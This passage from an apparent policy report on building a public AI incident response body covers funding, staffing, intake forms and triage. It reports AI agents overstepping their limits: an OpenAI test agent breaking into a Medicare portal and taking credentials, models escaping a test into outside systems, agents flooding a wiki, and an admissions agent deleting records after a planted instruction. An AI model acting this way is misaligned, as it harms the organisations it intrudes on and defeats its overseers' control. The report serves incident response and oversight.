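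States left for different reasons. Washington had a budget deficit, and its departure left nearly 500 local organisations without the ISAC's shared view of threats. Kentucky reviewed its own programmes and decided that membership was not worth the price. Connecticut found the money for one year but was unsure about the next. The 70% loss therefore does not measure how many members needed the service, since some had other protection and others may have barely used their membership while it was free. John Gilligan, the Center's chief executive, considered it a "huge success" to keep almost half the states at such short notice.

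The Center also counts almost 28,000 organisations that are entitled to join through statewide memberships, compared with a peak of just over 19,000 members when membership was free. Texas alone bought membership for more than 6,000 public bodies. The 2,895 organisations that had enrolled through their states are about a tenth of those entitled to, although the two figures may come from different months. Small organisations in these states had nothing to pay, so price cannot be the only obstacle. Many may not know that they are covered, or may have nobody with time to register. A response body for AI incidents could avoid this problem by automatically serving every organisation in its remit and asking for details when they call.

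Services changed less for members than for those who left. The Center cut staff and replaced welcome sessions for new members with a self-guided website tour, but members kept round-the-clock monitoring and help with incidents. Non-members can still read some threat reports about two weeks after members do, and security advisories typically become public within 72 hours of being emailed. A free tier called MS-ISAC Connect lets non-members attend events and talk to other organisations. Route Fifty reported that Carlos Kizzee, one of the Center's senior vice presidents, told county officials in February 2026 that he hoped to offer any organisation some initial help in an attack, whether or not it paid, but that the details were still being worked out.

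In *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, the Center for Internet Security judged that the change had little overall effect on the quality of its threat intelligence. The Center has an interest in saying so because it sells memberships, but the claim is plausible. The ISAC still collects data from about 400,000 protected devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors, and these numbers have fallen only slightly. An AI response body would lose more if its smallest members left, because network sensors can't detect faults such as a pharmacy chatbot giving the wrong dose, and the body learns of them mainly when somebody calls.

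### Who could pay

Every source of money leaves somebody out or gives the payer some influence over the body, and most do both.

| Source | Who tends to be left out | Influence the payer gains |
|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Nobody in the constituency, although callers may wait longer after a budget cut | Ministers can reduce the budget or discourage inquiries into the government's own AI |
| Sector levy | Organisations outside a licensed sector, such as a parish charity | Large companies can press for work on their own concerns, but cannot stop paying |
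| Membership fees | The smallest organisations, and those that do not expect an incident | Large members can demand seats on the board or threaten to leave |
| Grants | Anyone outside the grant's stated purpose, and everyone once it ends | The funder decides which services the money may buy |
| Fees per case | Callers who cannot pay, or do not yet know whether their problem is serious | The client can limit the investigation or stop it |
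| Model providers' contributions | Possibly customers of providers that do not contribute | A provider can withdraw money or tools after an unwelcome finding |

Per-case fees are hardest on small operators. If 400 cases had to cover the $2.7 million, each would cost $6,750. The clinic's receptionist would need the doctors' approval before calling, and they would probably wait to see whether another patient fainted. A fee also makes little sense when the investigation protects other people. If one pharmacy pays to find a fault in a chatbot, every other pharmacy using it benefits for free.

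Membership fees spread the cost more evenly, but wide fee bands can still be hard on small members. Health-ISAC charges $2,400 a year to any member with annual revenue under $100 million, with special rates for non-profits. A practice with two doctors could therefore pay the same as a hospital dozens of times its size. Fees also give members a say in how the body is run. The Multi-State ISAC now follows the guidance of its executive committee and member organisations, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center*. This arrangement is healthy if small members hold some of the votes, but it excludes organisations that could not afford to join.

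Grants can pay for work that has a clear end. *Grant Helps Users Prepare for Cyber Events* (gHale, 2026) reports that the University of Texas at San Antonio is using $7.6 million in continued federal funding to help states, local governments and tribes prepare for cyber incidents. Grants are poorly suited to a night desk, which needs funding every year.

A funder can also restrict what its grants buy, as the Multi-State ISAC's members found. CISA had offered grants as part of its replacement for the old arrangement, but the Department of Homeland Security barred recipients from spending them on the ISAC's services, according to StateScoop, a news site on state government technology. On 16 June 2026 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which helps run the grants, relaxed the rule. Recipients could buy the Center for Internet Security's services one at a time but could not pay a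 membership fee that bundled them. FEMA said it could not tell whether the cost of a bundle was reasonable, according to the Center's *Cybersecurity Grant Funding*.

FEMA has to account for public money, so its concern about itemised prices is fair, but its rule favoured services with a separate price, such as scanning, over a shared desk that members may never need to call. The Center for Internet Security has since announced, in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, that the grants can pay for membership too. The future of the grants is uncertain. The state and local programme expired in September 2025, and state technology chiefs were still asking Congress to renew it when SC Media's *NASCIO urges Congress to reauthorize grant program and address AI governance* appeared.

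Tax funding excludes the fewest callers, but the Multi-State ISAC depended on it for 20 years and lost it within seven months. Senator Mark Warner has since proposed a bill to restore the funding, according to GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026). A government setting up a new body could reduce this risk by committing money for several years at a time and requiring at least a year's notice of any cut, so that states and towns could budget for a replacement. Kizzee complained partly about the short notice, since many states had already passed their budgets when the ISAC began to charge.

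The two Dutch teams described earlier share costs in ways that a small country could copy. Municipalities fund the IBD jointly through their association, VNG, each contributing according to its population, so a village does not have to decide each year whether it can afford to join. Z-CERT has drawn on contributions from care organisations and subsidies from the health ministry. Neither arrangement guarantees funding, as the municipalities' 2025 motion to secure the IBD's funding showed.

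There is a good case for making model providers pay part of the body's costs. They earn money from the systems involved, and their decisions, such as replacing one model version with another, can cause incidents that a clinic cannot prevent. Voluntary contributions would be a bad way to collect the money, because a body that received a fifth of its budget from one provider might hesitate to warn thousands of schools about that provider's model, and outsiders would suspect it of hesitating even if it didn't. A levy set by law and collected by the tax authority would remove most of this influence, because the provider could not reduce its payment after a critical report.

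Providers would object that a levy charges careful companies for the failures of careless ones. That could justify a lower rate for companies whose models cause few serious cases, but it would give them a reason to dispute every finding. A levy based on revenue is simpler. Providers would also pass much of the cost on to customers, including clinics. This matters less, since a few cents on many subscriptions is easier for a clinic to pay than $6,750 after an incident. The levy would probably miss foreign providers with no local sales office, and open-weight models that people download for free.

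The most reliable funding mix for small operators would use taxation for the desk and a compulsory levy for the specialists, with no charge for calling. Large hospitals and companies could pay extra for services such as exercises and staff training. Grants could cover one-off costs such as case-management software.

### Hiring responders in advance

Some weeks will bring more serious cases than seven specialists can handle. A body can sign contracts in advance with companies that send responders on request, instead of employing enough people for the worst week. Z-CERT does this nationally with its four private partners, and the EU does it across Europe.

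The Cyber Solidarity Act, which took effect in February 2025, created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, hires private security companies to help contain major incidents and begin recovery. Each company must first pass an assessment of who owns and controls it, according to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*. The European Commission is contributing €36 million over three years. Split equally among the 27 member states, that is about €440,000 a year each, enough to employ perhaps three full-time specialists per country.

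Member states, EU institutions and some non-EU countries in the EU's Digital Europe funding programme can call on the Reserve. Its responders can help organisations in the critical sectors that NIS2 covers, such as health and energy, if the incident is significant or large-scale. The Reserve would be unlikely to help the clinic, because the clinic is too small for NIS2 and its incident involves one faulty assistant.

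It is unclear how often anyone has used the Reserve. Digital Watch's *EU extends Cybersecurity Reserve support to Ukraine* reports that the Council of the EU admitted Ukraine in 2026. The money need not be wasted in a year with few incidents, because countries can convert unused expert days into help with preparation and prevention, according to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025).

An AI response body could copy that rule. If it bought 200 days of expert time and used 120, it could use the other 80 to run exercises with schools and surgeries, or to test the chatbots that most of them use. The contracts would have to name the skills needed, because a company chosen for its work on ransomware may have nobody who can test a language model. They should also require a contractor to declare any work for the provider under investigation. Good AI testing companies are likely to have AI providers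 as clients, so the body would need contracts with at least two testing companies.

Contractors cannot replace the body's own staff entirely. Staff are needed to decide which cases to spend money on, explain findings to people without technical knowledge, and remember similar faults from earlier cases.

### Skills and playbooks

The duty handlers need to take a clear account from someone who is upset, recognise signs of a break-in, help the caller stop the system safely and know when to wake a specialist. They don't need to be machine-learning researchers. A good emergency dispatcher or hospital IT worker could learn the AI part in a few weeks.

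A sensible initial mix for the seven or so investigators would be three people who can test models and agents, two security analysts, one person who knows how to obtain records from vendors and protect personal data, and one who works with the sectors. This last person would keep a list of pharmacists, teachers and benefits officers the body can call, because a model tester cannot judge whether a dose is right.

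Model testers will be the hardest to hire. The $150,000 in the budget has to cover pension and other costs, and leading AI companies can pay far more. Universities and AI safety institutes could lend staff with current skills for a year or two. Model providers could also lend staff, but those people should not work on cases that involve their employer or its competitors.

Written procedures help a small team use these people well. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank priorities in AI security. Frameworks and playbooks for responding to incidents came third for cost-effectiveness but did not make the top ten for importance. The paper discloses that several contributors work for companies that sell AI security services, and the ranking concerns security more than ordinary model errors. Still, the result makes sense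 for a response body with little money. One good set of instructions for switching off a website assistant costs little and could serve thousands of clinics, whereas an additional investigator can work on about 55 cases a year.

### Equipment that travels

The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan mentions "fly-away kits" as an example of the technical capabilities that incident response teams should adapt for AI. In computer security, a fly-away kit is a set of equipment that responders keep packed so they can leave for a victim's site at short notice. It usually includes laptops, storage, network monitoring equipment and tools for copying disks without changing them.

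The clinic's assistant runs on somebody else's computers, so a disk copier would find little of use at the surgery. A kit for model-behaviour incidents would consist mostly of accounts and software:

- test accounts with the main model providers, including access to older versions where providers still keep them
- a program that asks a model the same question many times and stores every answer with the time and version
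- an isolated copy of common office tools, where an agent can send an email or make a payment without affecting anyone
- secure storage for transcripts, with software that removes patients' names
- a computer powerful enough to run open-weight models, for cases where a vendor hosts the model itself

Responders would still need the traditional equipment to handle intrusions and incidents involving AI systems that run inside a factory or hospital. They would also need to check their accounts with model providers regularly, because a provider may retire a model version or change its terms, and discovering this during an incident would delay the response by hours.

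### Tools from the AI companies

On 3 September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI for state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Participants of different sizes and levels of experience will use OpenAI's technology to find security weaknesses, check whether they are real, decide which to fix first and help repair them. The partners plan to publish guidance and lessons for other public bodies.

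Many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). An AI tool that picks out the ten warnings that matter from 300 could save a team like that weeks of work. But the Center's pilot with OpenAI requires somebody to act on the results, and it deals with security weaknesses, so it would not show a council why its benefits assistant had started to give tenants the wrong deadline.

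A response body that adopted such tools would also depend on companies whose products it may have to investigate. Suppose the council's assistant runs on an OpenAI model, and the body uses another OpenAI model to read the transcripts and suggest a cause. The second model might have the same weaknesses as the first, and the council could reasonably question a finding that cleared OpenAI. OpenAI could also change the price or end the free access once staff had come to rely on it. The body can limit these problems by keeping its records in a format that other tools can read, and by having a person or another company's model check each serious finding.

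### Emergency access to strong models

In an October 2026 opinion article in Mint, Yale Law School students Dagher and Xiao proposed that the United States set up an emergency service for victims of cyberattacks. The service would give them temporary access to the strongest AI models, with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers face.

Providers build filters into their models to stop people from using them to hack. The filters can also block defenders, because the analysis needed to repel an attack can resemble the analysis needed to carry one out. Dagher and Xiao report that during a 48-hour attack on OpenCode, a company that makes a coding tool, frontier models helped its staff at first and then refused to continue. OpenAI already had a programme that gives approved defenders wider access. OpenCode had applied before the attack, and its approval happened to arrive while the attack was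 under way.

Under the proposal, access would be monitored and limited to a period such as 72 hours, and the government would help confirm who was asking for it. CISA already knows nearly 7,800 critical infrastructure organisations that use its free scanning service, and since late 2022 it has warned organisations more than 4,300 times that an attack was under way.

Misuse is the most serious risk. A criminal could pretend to be a victim, take over a real victim's account, or stage an attack on a company he controls. Dagher and Xiao argue that the penalty for lying to a federal agency should deter impostors. It might deter an American business owner, but a foreign criminal gang has little reason to fear one more charge. Three days would also give an intruder plenty of time to look for weaknesses in other people's systems. Live monitoring by people who can cut off access would protect better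 than the threat of prosecution, though it would need staff at all hours.

CISA's list of known organisations does not include most small businesses, and even if the clinic qualified for such access, its receptionist would not know what to ask a powerful model. Giving the access to the response body would be safer and more useful. Providers could check its staff in advance and log what they did, and the staff could practise before an emergency. A few dozen trained people are also much easier to monitor than thousands of victims.

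This would leave the providers with a lot of power over public emergency response. They would decide which bodies qualify, what the models may do and when to end the arrangement. A government that relied on one company might also be slow to regulate it. A contract could require several months' notice before a provider withdraws access, and the body could arrange access with at least two companies. It should also keep an open-weight model on its own machines, even a weaker one, so that its staff still have a model to use if the companies refuse.

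Emergency access of this kind is meant for attacks. When an assistant gives bad medical advice and no attacker is involved, investigators need the version that gave the advice and rarely need a model with fewer restrictions.

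## Taking reports and reaching those affected

A response body can't start work until somebody reports an incident. Usually that will be an operator, such as the clinic's receptionist calling after a patient faints. But sometimes only the model provider knows that something has gone wrong. The cycling club's treasurer saw a strange login at three in the morning, but many victims of a stray agent would not notice even that. In such cases the provider has to tell the body, and the body has to find the victim and explain what happened. A 2026 case in Australia shows how many ways this can go wrong.

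### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia, the government agency that runs the Medicare public health insurance scheme, has a web portal where researchers can look up health statistics. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). When the model had trouble finding the figure, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, then gained unauthorised access to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

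In November, at a senator's request, the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. The dates below are in Canberra time and come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from those documents.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am (18 June in the US) | The agent gains unauthorised access | 0 |
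| 12 August (11 August in the US) | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 14 September | They begin checking whether the weakness is real | 87 |
| 15 September | They confirm it, and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) learns of the breach | 88 |
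| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The public learns of it | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach while investigating a different one. In July, according to its own report, several of its models had escaped a cybersecurity test and entered outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then searched billions of earlier training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. Services Australia had not noticed the breach. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed it might never have come to light without the company's email.

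That email went to an address where the public can report security problems. Staff checked the inbox once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, so the message waited almost 36 hours. It was five paragraphs long, and OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI to write parts of it, although people reviewed and sent the final version. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, which takes these details from Guardian Australia, adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, nine days before the company sent the email. Critics asked why the company had not raised the breach at that meeting.

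Some of what OpenAI first told the agency also needed correcting. In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, such as passwords and access keys. By late September, IT-Online reports, OpenAI was saying that the agent had retrieved credentials. iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* suggests this may explain the government's alarm. OpenAI still had no evidence that anybody's medical records were involved.

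Officials revised their account too. When the government announced the breach, Marles said the model's contact with three other Australian websites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later disclosed that its model had also obtained configuration details and operational logs from one of them, a New South Wales crime statistics tool.

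### Where the days went

OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 29 to tell Services Australia, which makes 83. (Mixing the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email gives 84.)

A delay of this length can destroy evidence. An agency that deletes its server logs after 90 days would have had seven days left to save the record of the breach when the email arrived, and two when the ASD heard. By the time the prime minister's office heard, the record would have been gone. OpenAI would still have had its own record of what the agent did, but nobody could have checked it against the victim's.

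A national contact point with one well-known address and phone number, staffed at all hours, could have removed some of these delays. It could have done little about the first 54 days, because neither OpenAI nor Services Australia knew there was anything to report. No public body could search for such cases itself, either. According to Information Age, OpenAI said around the end of September that it was using about 7,000 dedicated processors to search 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI says its newer monitoring would have caught the agent at the time and alerted staff. If so, better monitoring by providers would save far more time than anything a government could do.

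The 29 days are harder to judge. Kwon told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and had since learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information". A contact point that openly accepts incomplete reports might have made it easier to call earlier. But OpenAI met the deputy prime minister during those weeks, so not knowing whom to contact can't have been the main obstacle.

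A legal deadline would probably have helped more. Under a rule like the EU's 24-hour early warning, OpenAI would have had to report by about 13 August, when an agency that keeps logs for 90 days would still have had 35 days to save them. Australia now plans to make AI companies alert the government quickly (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). Such deadlines usually run from the moment a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company can gain time by being slow to classify an odd log entry as an incident. To check for this, the public body could ask to see when the company's staff first flagged the entry.

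Five days passed within government between the email arriving and the ASD hearing of it, and a contact point could have prevented most of that delay. Somebody would have read the message at 2.42 in the morning and told the ASD and the other offices that day. Confirming the weakness would still have taken a while, but the work need not have waited for Monday. Services Australia already had a 24-hour security operations centre, yet an important email still sat unread in a mailbox, so paying for night staff achieves little unless somebody makes sure reports reach them.

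Of the 88 days before the ASD heard of the incident, discovery took 61%, OpenAI's delay in reporting 33%, and the government's handling 6%. The unread email accounts for less than two days. Even so, the last five days would have used up most of the time the agency in the example had left to save its logs. The body's first message to any victim should therefore be to stop deleting logs, which takes a few minutes and does no harm if the report turns out to be wrong.

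### Other late disclosures

In early September 2026, outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective brought another OpenAI case to light. They reported that the company's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

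The length of OpenAI's delay is less clear than in the Medicare case. The agents' activity went back to mid-May. Reuters reported that OpenAI had known for weeks and kept quiet while it dealt with criticism over Hugging Face. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI instead said it had kept quiet because the episode was similar to ones it had already shared. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that the company did not immediately reply when a reporter asked what it had known and why it had waited. OpenAI has therefore confirmed that it stayed silent, but its account does not include the date it found out.

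In its explanation, OpenAI also treats telling the public and telling the victim as one decision. A company can reasonably decide that a tenth similar case does not need its own press release, but the person who runs the wiki needs to know about the posts however many other websites the agents have written to. Similarly, Google's four-month delay in publicly confirming that Gemini had breached three companies does not show when those companies were told, since a private warning may come long before a public confirmation, or after it.

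OpenAI appears to have become faster at notifying those affected. By 6 October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It now notifies those affected immediately and sends them regular updates, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), and it is reviewing tests as far back as November 2025. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that the company told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. This is one case, from weeks when politicians and reporters were watching closely, so it is weak evidence of what the company will do under less scrutiny. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI also commits to working with Australia on how developers and governments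 identify and disclose such behaviour.

Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. That is somewhat reassuring, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the search. A response body would have to rely on the company's finding unless the law let an auditor check a sample of the transcripts.

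Slow reporting is not limited to AI companies. Services Australia reported 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator over seven financial years, and it took 50 or more days to report 117 of them after becoming aware of them, compared with OpenAI's 29 days, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The figures come from an audit by the national audit office, ANAO, which judged the agency only "partly effective" in managing clients' privacy. An agency that is slow to report its own breaches may also be slow to act on someone else's report, so providers have another reason to notify a response body as well as the victim.

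### When a provider calls

The body should publish one address and one phone number for providers, and treat a notice as delivered only when a person has confirmed receiving it. If no confirmation comes within an hour, the provider calls again. A first notice can be short:

- which organisation or internet address the agent reached, and when, with the time zone
- what the agent read, copied, changed or sent, as far as the provider knows
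- whether the agent still has access
- which records the provider holds and how long it will keep them
- what the provider has not yet checked
- the name of somebody the body can call at any hour

The list of what had not yet been checked could have prevented some confusion in the Medicare case. "No evidence of access to credentials" can mean that the company searched carefully and found none, or that it had not finished searching. A victim who assumes the search was complete may keep using stolen passwords for another two weeks.

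The handler also has to confirm that the notice is genuine, because a criminal could pose as a well-known AI company and send an urgent email about a breach to get a victim to open an attachment. The handler should call the provider on a number the body already has on file.

The affected organisation can be hard to identify. In the cycling club's case, the developer might know only the internet address its agent entered, which could belong to the company that hosts the club's website and 5,000 others. The handler asks the hosting company who the customer is and then calls the treasurer. He may well think the call is a scam, so she invites him to look up the body's number and call back. She then tells him that a company's test agent copied the membership list, and when. She advises him to keep his logs and change the administrator password, and warns that he may have to inform his members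 and the data protection authority. If he doesn't know how to save the logs, she stays on the line to help or asks the hosting company to do it.

A provider could do all this itself, and for a bank or a ministry a direct call to the security department will usually be quickest. But at a small organisation, a technical email in English might end up in the treasurer's spam folder, or go to a volunteer who left the club two years ago. The treasurer would also have to rely on the company responsible for the intrusion to tell him how bad it was. The provider should still notify him directly where it can, but the body should check that he has understood the notice and knows what to do.

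### A report form for callers without expertise

A small operator needs a form that a handler can fill in over the phone in about ten minutes. In the workshop slides *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Violet Turri (2026) of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute gives three reasons why AI incidents are hard to document. An AI system's failures depend heavily on where people use it, its data and its components. A fault can enter at many points, including a data update, retraining, or a change made in response to an earlier incident. The cause is also difficult to work out from the system's observable behaviour.

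The form should therefore record the setting, the timing and the behaviour, and leave the cause to the investigators. It needs only seven questions and the caller's name and number. The table shows how the pharmacist might answer the questions after the father complains about the wrong paracetamol dose.

| Question | The pharmacist's answer | How the handler can fill a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Is it still happening? | "It's on our website now." | Open the website and look |
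| Which AI system is it, and who supplies it? | "The chat box. Our web company put it in." | Ask for the name on the last invoice |
| Which version? | "No idea." | Ask the vendor which version was running at that time |
| When did it happen, and when did it last work properly? | "Last night, about ten. We tried it in March and it was fine." | Check the time on a screenshot or receipt |
| What did the person type, and what exactly did the system answer or do? | "He's sent me a picture of it." | Ask the vendor to save the transcript |
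| Which accounts, files or devices can the system use? | "Just our leaflets, I think." | Assume it can use more until the vendor confirms the settings |
| Who has it affected, and who else could it affect? | "One little girl, and she's all right. Maybe 30 people a day use it." | Ask the vendor for the number of conversations |

The handler first asks whether the incident is still going on. If the chatbot is still giving out doses, she gets the pharmacist to save a screenshot and switch the chatbot off before they continue with the form. If saving the screenshot would take more than a minute, they skip it, since the vendor probably has a transcript.

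Exact words matter more than a caller might expect. To reproduce the answer, an investigator needs the father's question exactly as he typed it, including spelling mistakes, because a slightly different question may get the right dose. "It gave him the wrong dose" is a fair summary but doesn't give the investigator enough to work with. If the version number is missing, the exact time can make up for it, because the vendor or provider can look up which version was running then.

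The question about connected accounts often takes ten seconds to answer for a chatbot, but it matters much more for an agent. The accountant whose agent paid a fraudster might describe it as "the thing that does my emails" and forget that it can also use the business bank account and her clients' shared folders. The handler should ask about email, payments, files, calendars and passwords one by one.

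Turri suggests linking incident reports to the registries in which some governments list AI systems, with each system's purpose, inputs, outputs and the people responsible for it. A response body could then fill in much of the report form from the registry. This would work best if vendors kept the entries up to date for all their customers, since a pharmacy that doesn't know its chatbot's version is unlikely to update a registry when the version changes.

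She also recommends a channel for de-identified reports, so that engineers and whistleblowers can describe failures in detail without fear of the consequences. One model is NASA's confidential reporting system for American pilots and other aviation staff, which removes the reporter's identity from a report once analysts have asked any follow-up questions. A response body would also need to know who the reporter is at first, because it can't call back an anonymous pharmacist to say that the chatbot is dangerous. It could store names separately from case files, use them while the case is open, and delete them afterwards if the reporter wishes.

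Turri also proposes a mandatory, federally overseen repository of first-hand reports that officials could verify and investigate. That is sensible for large developers, but small operators should be able to get help after answering only the first question.

### Deciding who gets help first

Suppose two handlers are on duty at nine on a Monday morning when three calls arrive.

- **A college.** An agent that helps run admissions followed an instruction planted in an application and deleted student records. Nobody can enrol. The college's six IT staff have disconnected the agent and have a backup from the night before.
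- **A pharmacy.** The chatbot is still giving parents three times the correct dose of paracetamol. About 30 people a day use it, and the pharmacy has no IT staff.
- **A council.** For six weeks an assistant has been telling tenants that they have 60 days to challenge a decision about their housing benefit, when they have 30. About 1,200 tenants have asked. The council's small IT team has never examined a language model.

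The 2012 edition of NIST's incident response guide contains a short severity scale that many security teams have used or adapted. It is still a clear example of how computer security ranks incidents. Handlers rate three things:

- **Functional impact** runs from none, through lost efficiency and the loss of a critical service for some users, to the loss of a critical service for everyone.
- **Information impact** is none, a breach of personal data, a breach of proprietary information, or a loss of integrity, which means that somebody changed or deleted sensitive or proprietary information.
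- **Recoverability** depends on how predictable the recovery time is and whether the organisation needs extra resources or outside help. The worst rating is for incidents from which recovery is impossible, such as the publication of stolen data.

| Case | Functional impact | Information impact | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| College | High | Integrity loss | Regular: its own staff can restore the backup |
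| Pharmacy | None: the chatbot answers everyone | None | Regular: the pharmacy can switch it off |
| Council | None: the assistant answers everyone | None | Regular: the vendor can correct the text |

The college ranks first on this scale, and the other two callers tie for last, with the lowest possible rating in every column. A body that followed the table would send its specialists to the college, the only caller with six IT staff and a working backup.

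The ranking changes if handlers ask how many people could be hurt and how badly, whether the harm is reversible, and how much the caller can do alone.

| Case | Harm | Spread | Can anyone undo it? | Caller's own capacity | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | A child could suffer liver failure | About 30 users a day, and more if other pharmacies use the chatbot | Perhaps not | None | 1 |
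| Council | Tenants could lose money or their homes | 1,200 so far, and about 200 more each week | Partly, if the council accepts late challenges | Low | 2 |
| College | Students can't enrol for a day or two | Everyone enrolling that week | Yes, from the backup | High | 3 |

The pharmacy comes first because someone could die and the chatbot is still running. Handling this report need not take long. One handler helps the pharmacist switch the chatbot off and asks her to find out who used it over the weekend. That removes most of the danger, though parents who have already read the advice may still act on it.

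The council will take much more of the specialists' time. If one tenant in 20 relies on the wrong date and misses the real deadline, 60 households have already lost their chance to challenge a decision, and another ten will lose it every week. None of them knows that the assistant caused the problem. It stayed available, gave polite answers and leaked nothing. A tenant who misses a deadline will probably blame herself, so the council may never receive many complaints.

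The NIST scale underrates such cases because it measures damage to an organisation's services and information and the effort of recovery. This works for ransomware, which usually harms people outside the organisation by stopping its services or leaking its data, but it works badly when a system runs normally and gives people wrong answers. The scale fits a council's benefits assistant poorly because NIST wrote it for teams ranking computer security incidents.

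A handler could argue that the council has lost the ability to give some users correct benefits advice, which would raise its functional impact on the scale to medium. The council would still rank below the college, and the rating would depend on how the handler interpreted the scale. It is better to ask directly about harm to people.

Ranking by harm also has weaknesses. The figures for spread are guesses in the first hour, and frightened or articulate callers may get higher estimates than others. Giving weight to a caller's capacity may also seem unfair to the college, which paid for IT staff and backups and now waits behind organisations that did not. The body can reduce this unfairness by using capacity mainly to decide what kind of help to give. While the first handler deals with the pharmacy, the second can spend 15 minutes checking that the college's agent has lost its access and that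 no stolen password is still in use, then pass the case to a security analyst. If an attacker were still inside the college's systems, or the backup had failed, the college would move up the ranking.

Handlers should also revisit a ranking whenever the facts change. When Australia announced the Medicare breach, Marles called its impact "relatively minor", which was a fair judgement based on the facts in OpenAI's first email. News that the agent had retrieved credentials would have justified a higher priority, because anyone with a working password may be able to enter other systems. Handlers should also raise the priority if a second branch of the pharmacy calls about the same wrong dose, even if the first branch has already switched off its chatbot.

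## Investigating and containing a model-behaviour incident

After a handler has dealt with the immediate danger, somebody has to find the cause, repair the system and decide whether people can safely use it again. Security teams have decades of practice at this, but they usually expect to find an intruder to remove or a software flaw to patch. When a model misbehaves without an attacker, there may be neither, and the investigator can usually examine the model only by prompting it.

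### The six steps compared

Suppose two clinics call for help. At the first, a thief has used a stolen password to copy the appointment book. At the second, nobody has broken in, but the website assistant has told patients to stop taking their blood-pressure tablets before a routine blood test.

| Step | Stolen password | Bad advice from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sign that something is wrong | A login from an unfamiliar place at an odd hour | A patient faints, while the assistant appears to be working normally |
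| Evidence | Login records and a list of the files the thief opened | The conversation, the assistant's instructions and documents, and the model version |
| Cause | One weakness, the stolen password | Perhaps several conditions, each harmless without the others |
| Containment | Lock the account and end any open sessions | Switch the assistant off and find the patients who have read the advice |
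| Repair | Change the password and require a second proof of identity | Change the documents, instructions or model version, or stop the assistant answering such questions |
| Proof of recovery | The old password no longer works | Wrong answers are rare enough over a large number of tests |

The first clinic can check its repair in a minute by trying the old password. If the second clinic asks its assistant the same question again, it may get a correct answer, but the next patient may still get a wrong one. Some intrusions are harder to repair than the first clinic's, because a skilled intruder may leave hidden ways back in and the security team may never be sure it has found them all. But a single test can usually confirm that the team has closed one it did find.

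The causes also differ. Microsoft says that in an ordinary incident staff find the bug and fix it, whereas an AI system's bad behaviour can come from a combination of its training, later adjustments, what the user typed and the documents it retrieved. It advises teams to plan for investigations that narrow down the causes without finding a single defect. Microsoft sells AI models, so it benefits if people accept that a harmful answer may not come from a single defect. Still, a combination of causes is quite plausible, and the incident at the second clinic turns out to have one.

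### Findings from NIST's workshop

In November 2026 NIST published Internal Report 8621, its account of the May workshop on AI incidents, which more than 400 people attended. MeriTalk quotes the report's warning that response cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI.

Monitoring was one of the gaps. Tools that watch networks, computers and user accounts may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents, according to ExecutiveGov. Participants wanted records from inside the AI system showing what it read, what steps it took and which tools it used. A NIST study of deployed AI systems, published in March, had found related problems. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* lists logs scattered across different systems, gradual and hard-to-detect declines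 in performance, and a shortage of specialists.

A clinic could do some monitoring without new software by having a doctor read ten conversations a week. She would soon notice a mistake that the assistant made in one in 20 conversations, but would have only a 23% chance of seeing, within a year, one that it made in one in 2,000. She would do better to search the transcripts for the names of medicines and read those conversations first.

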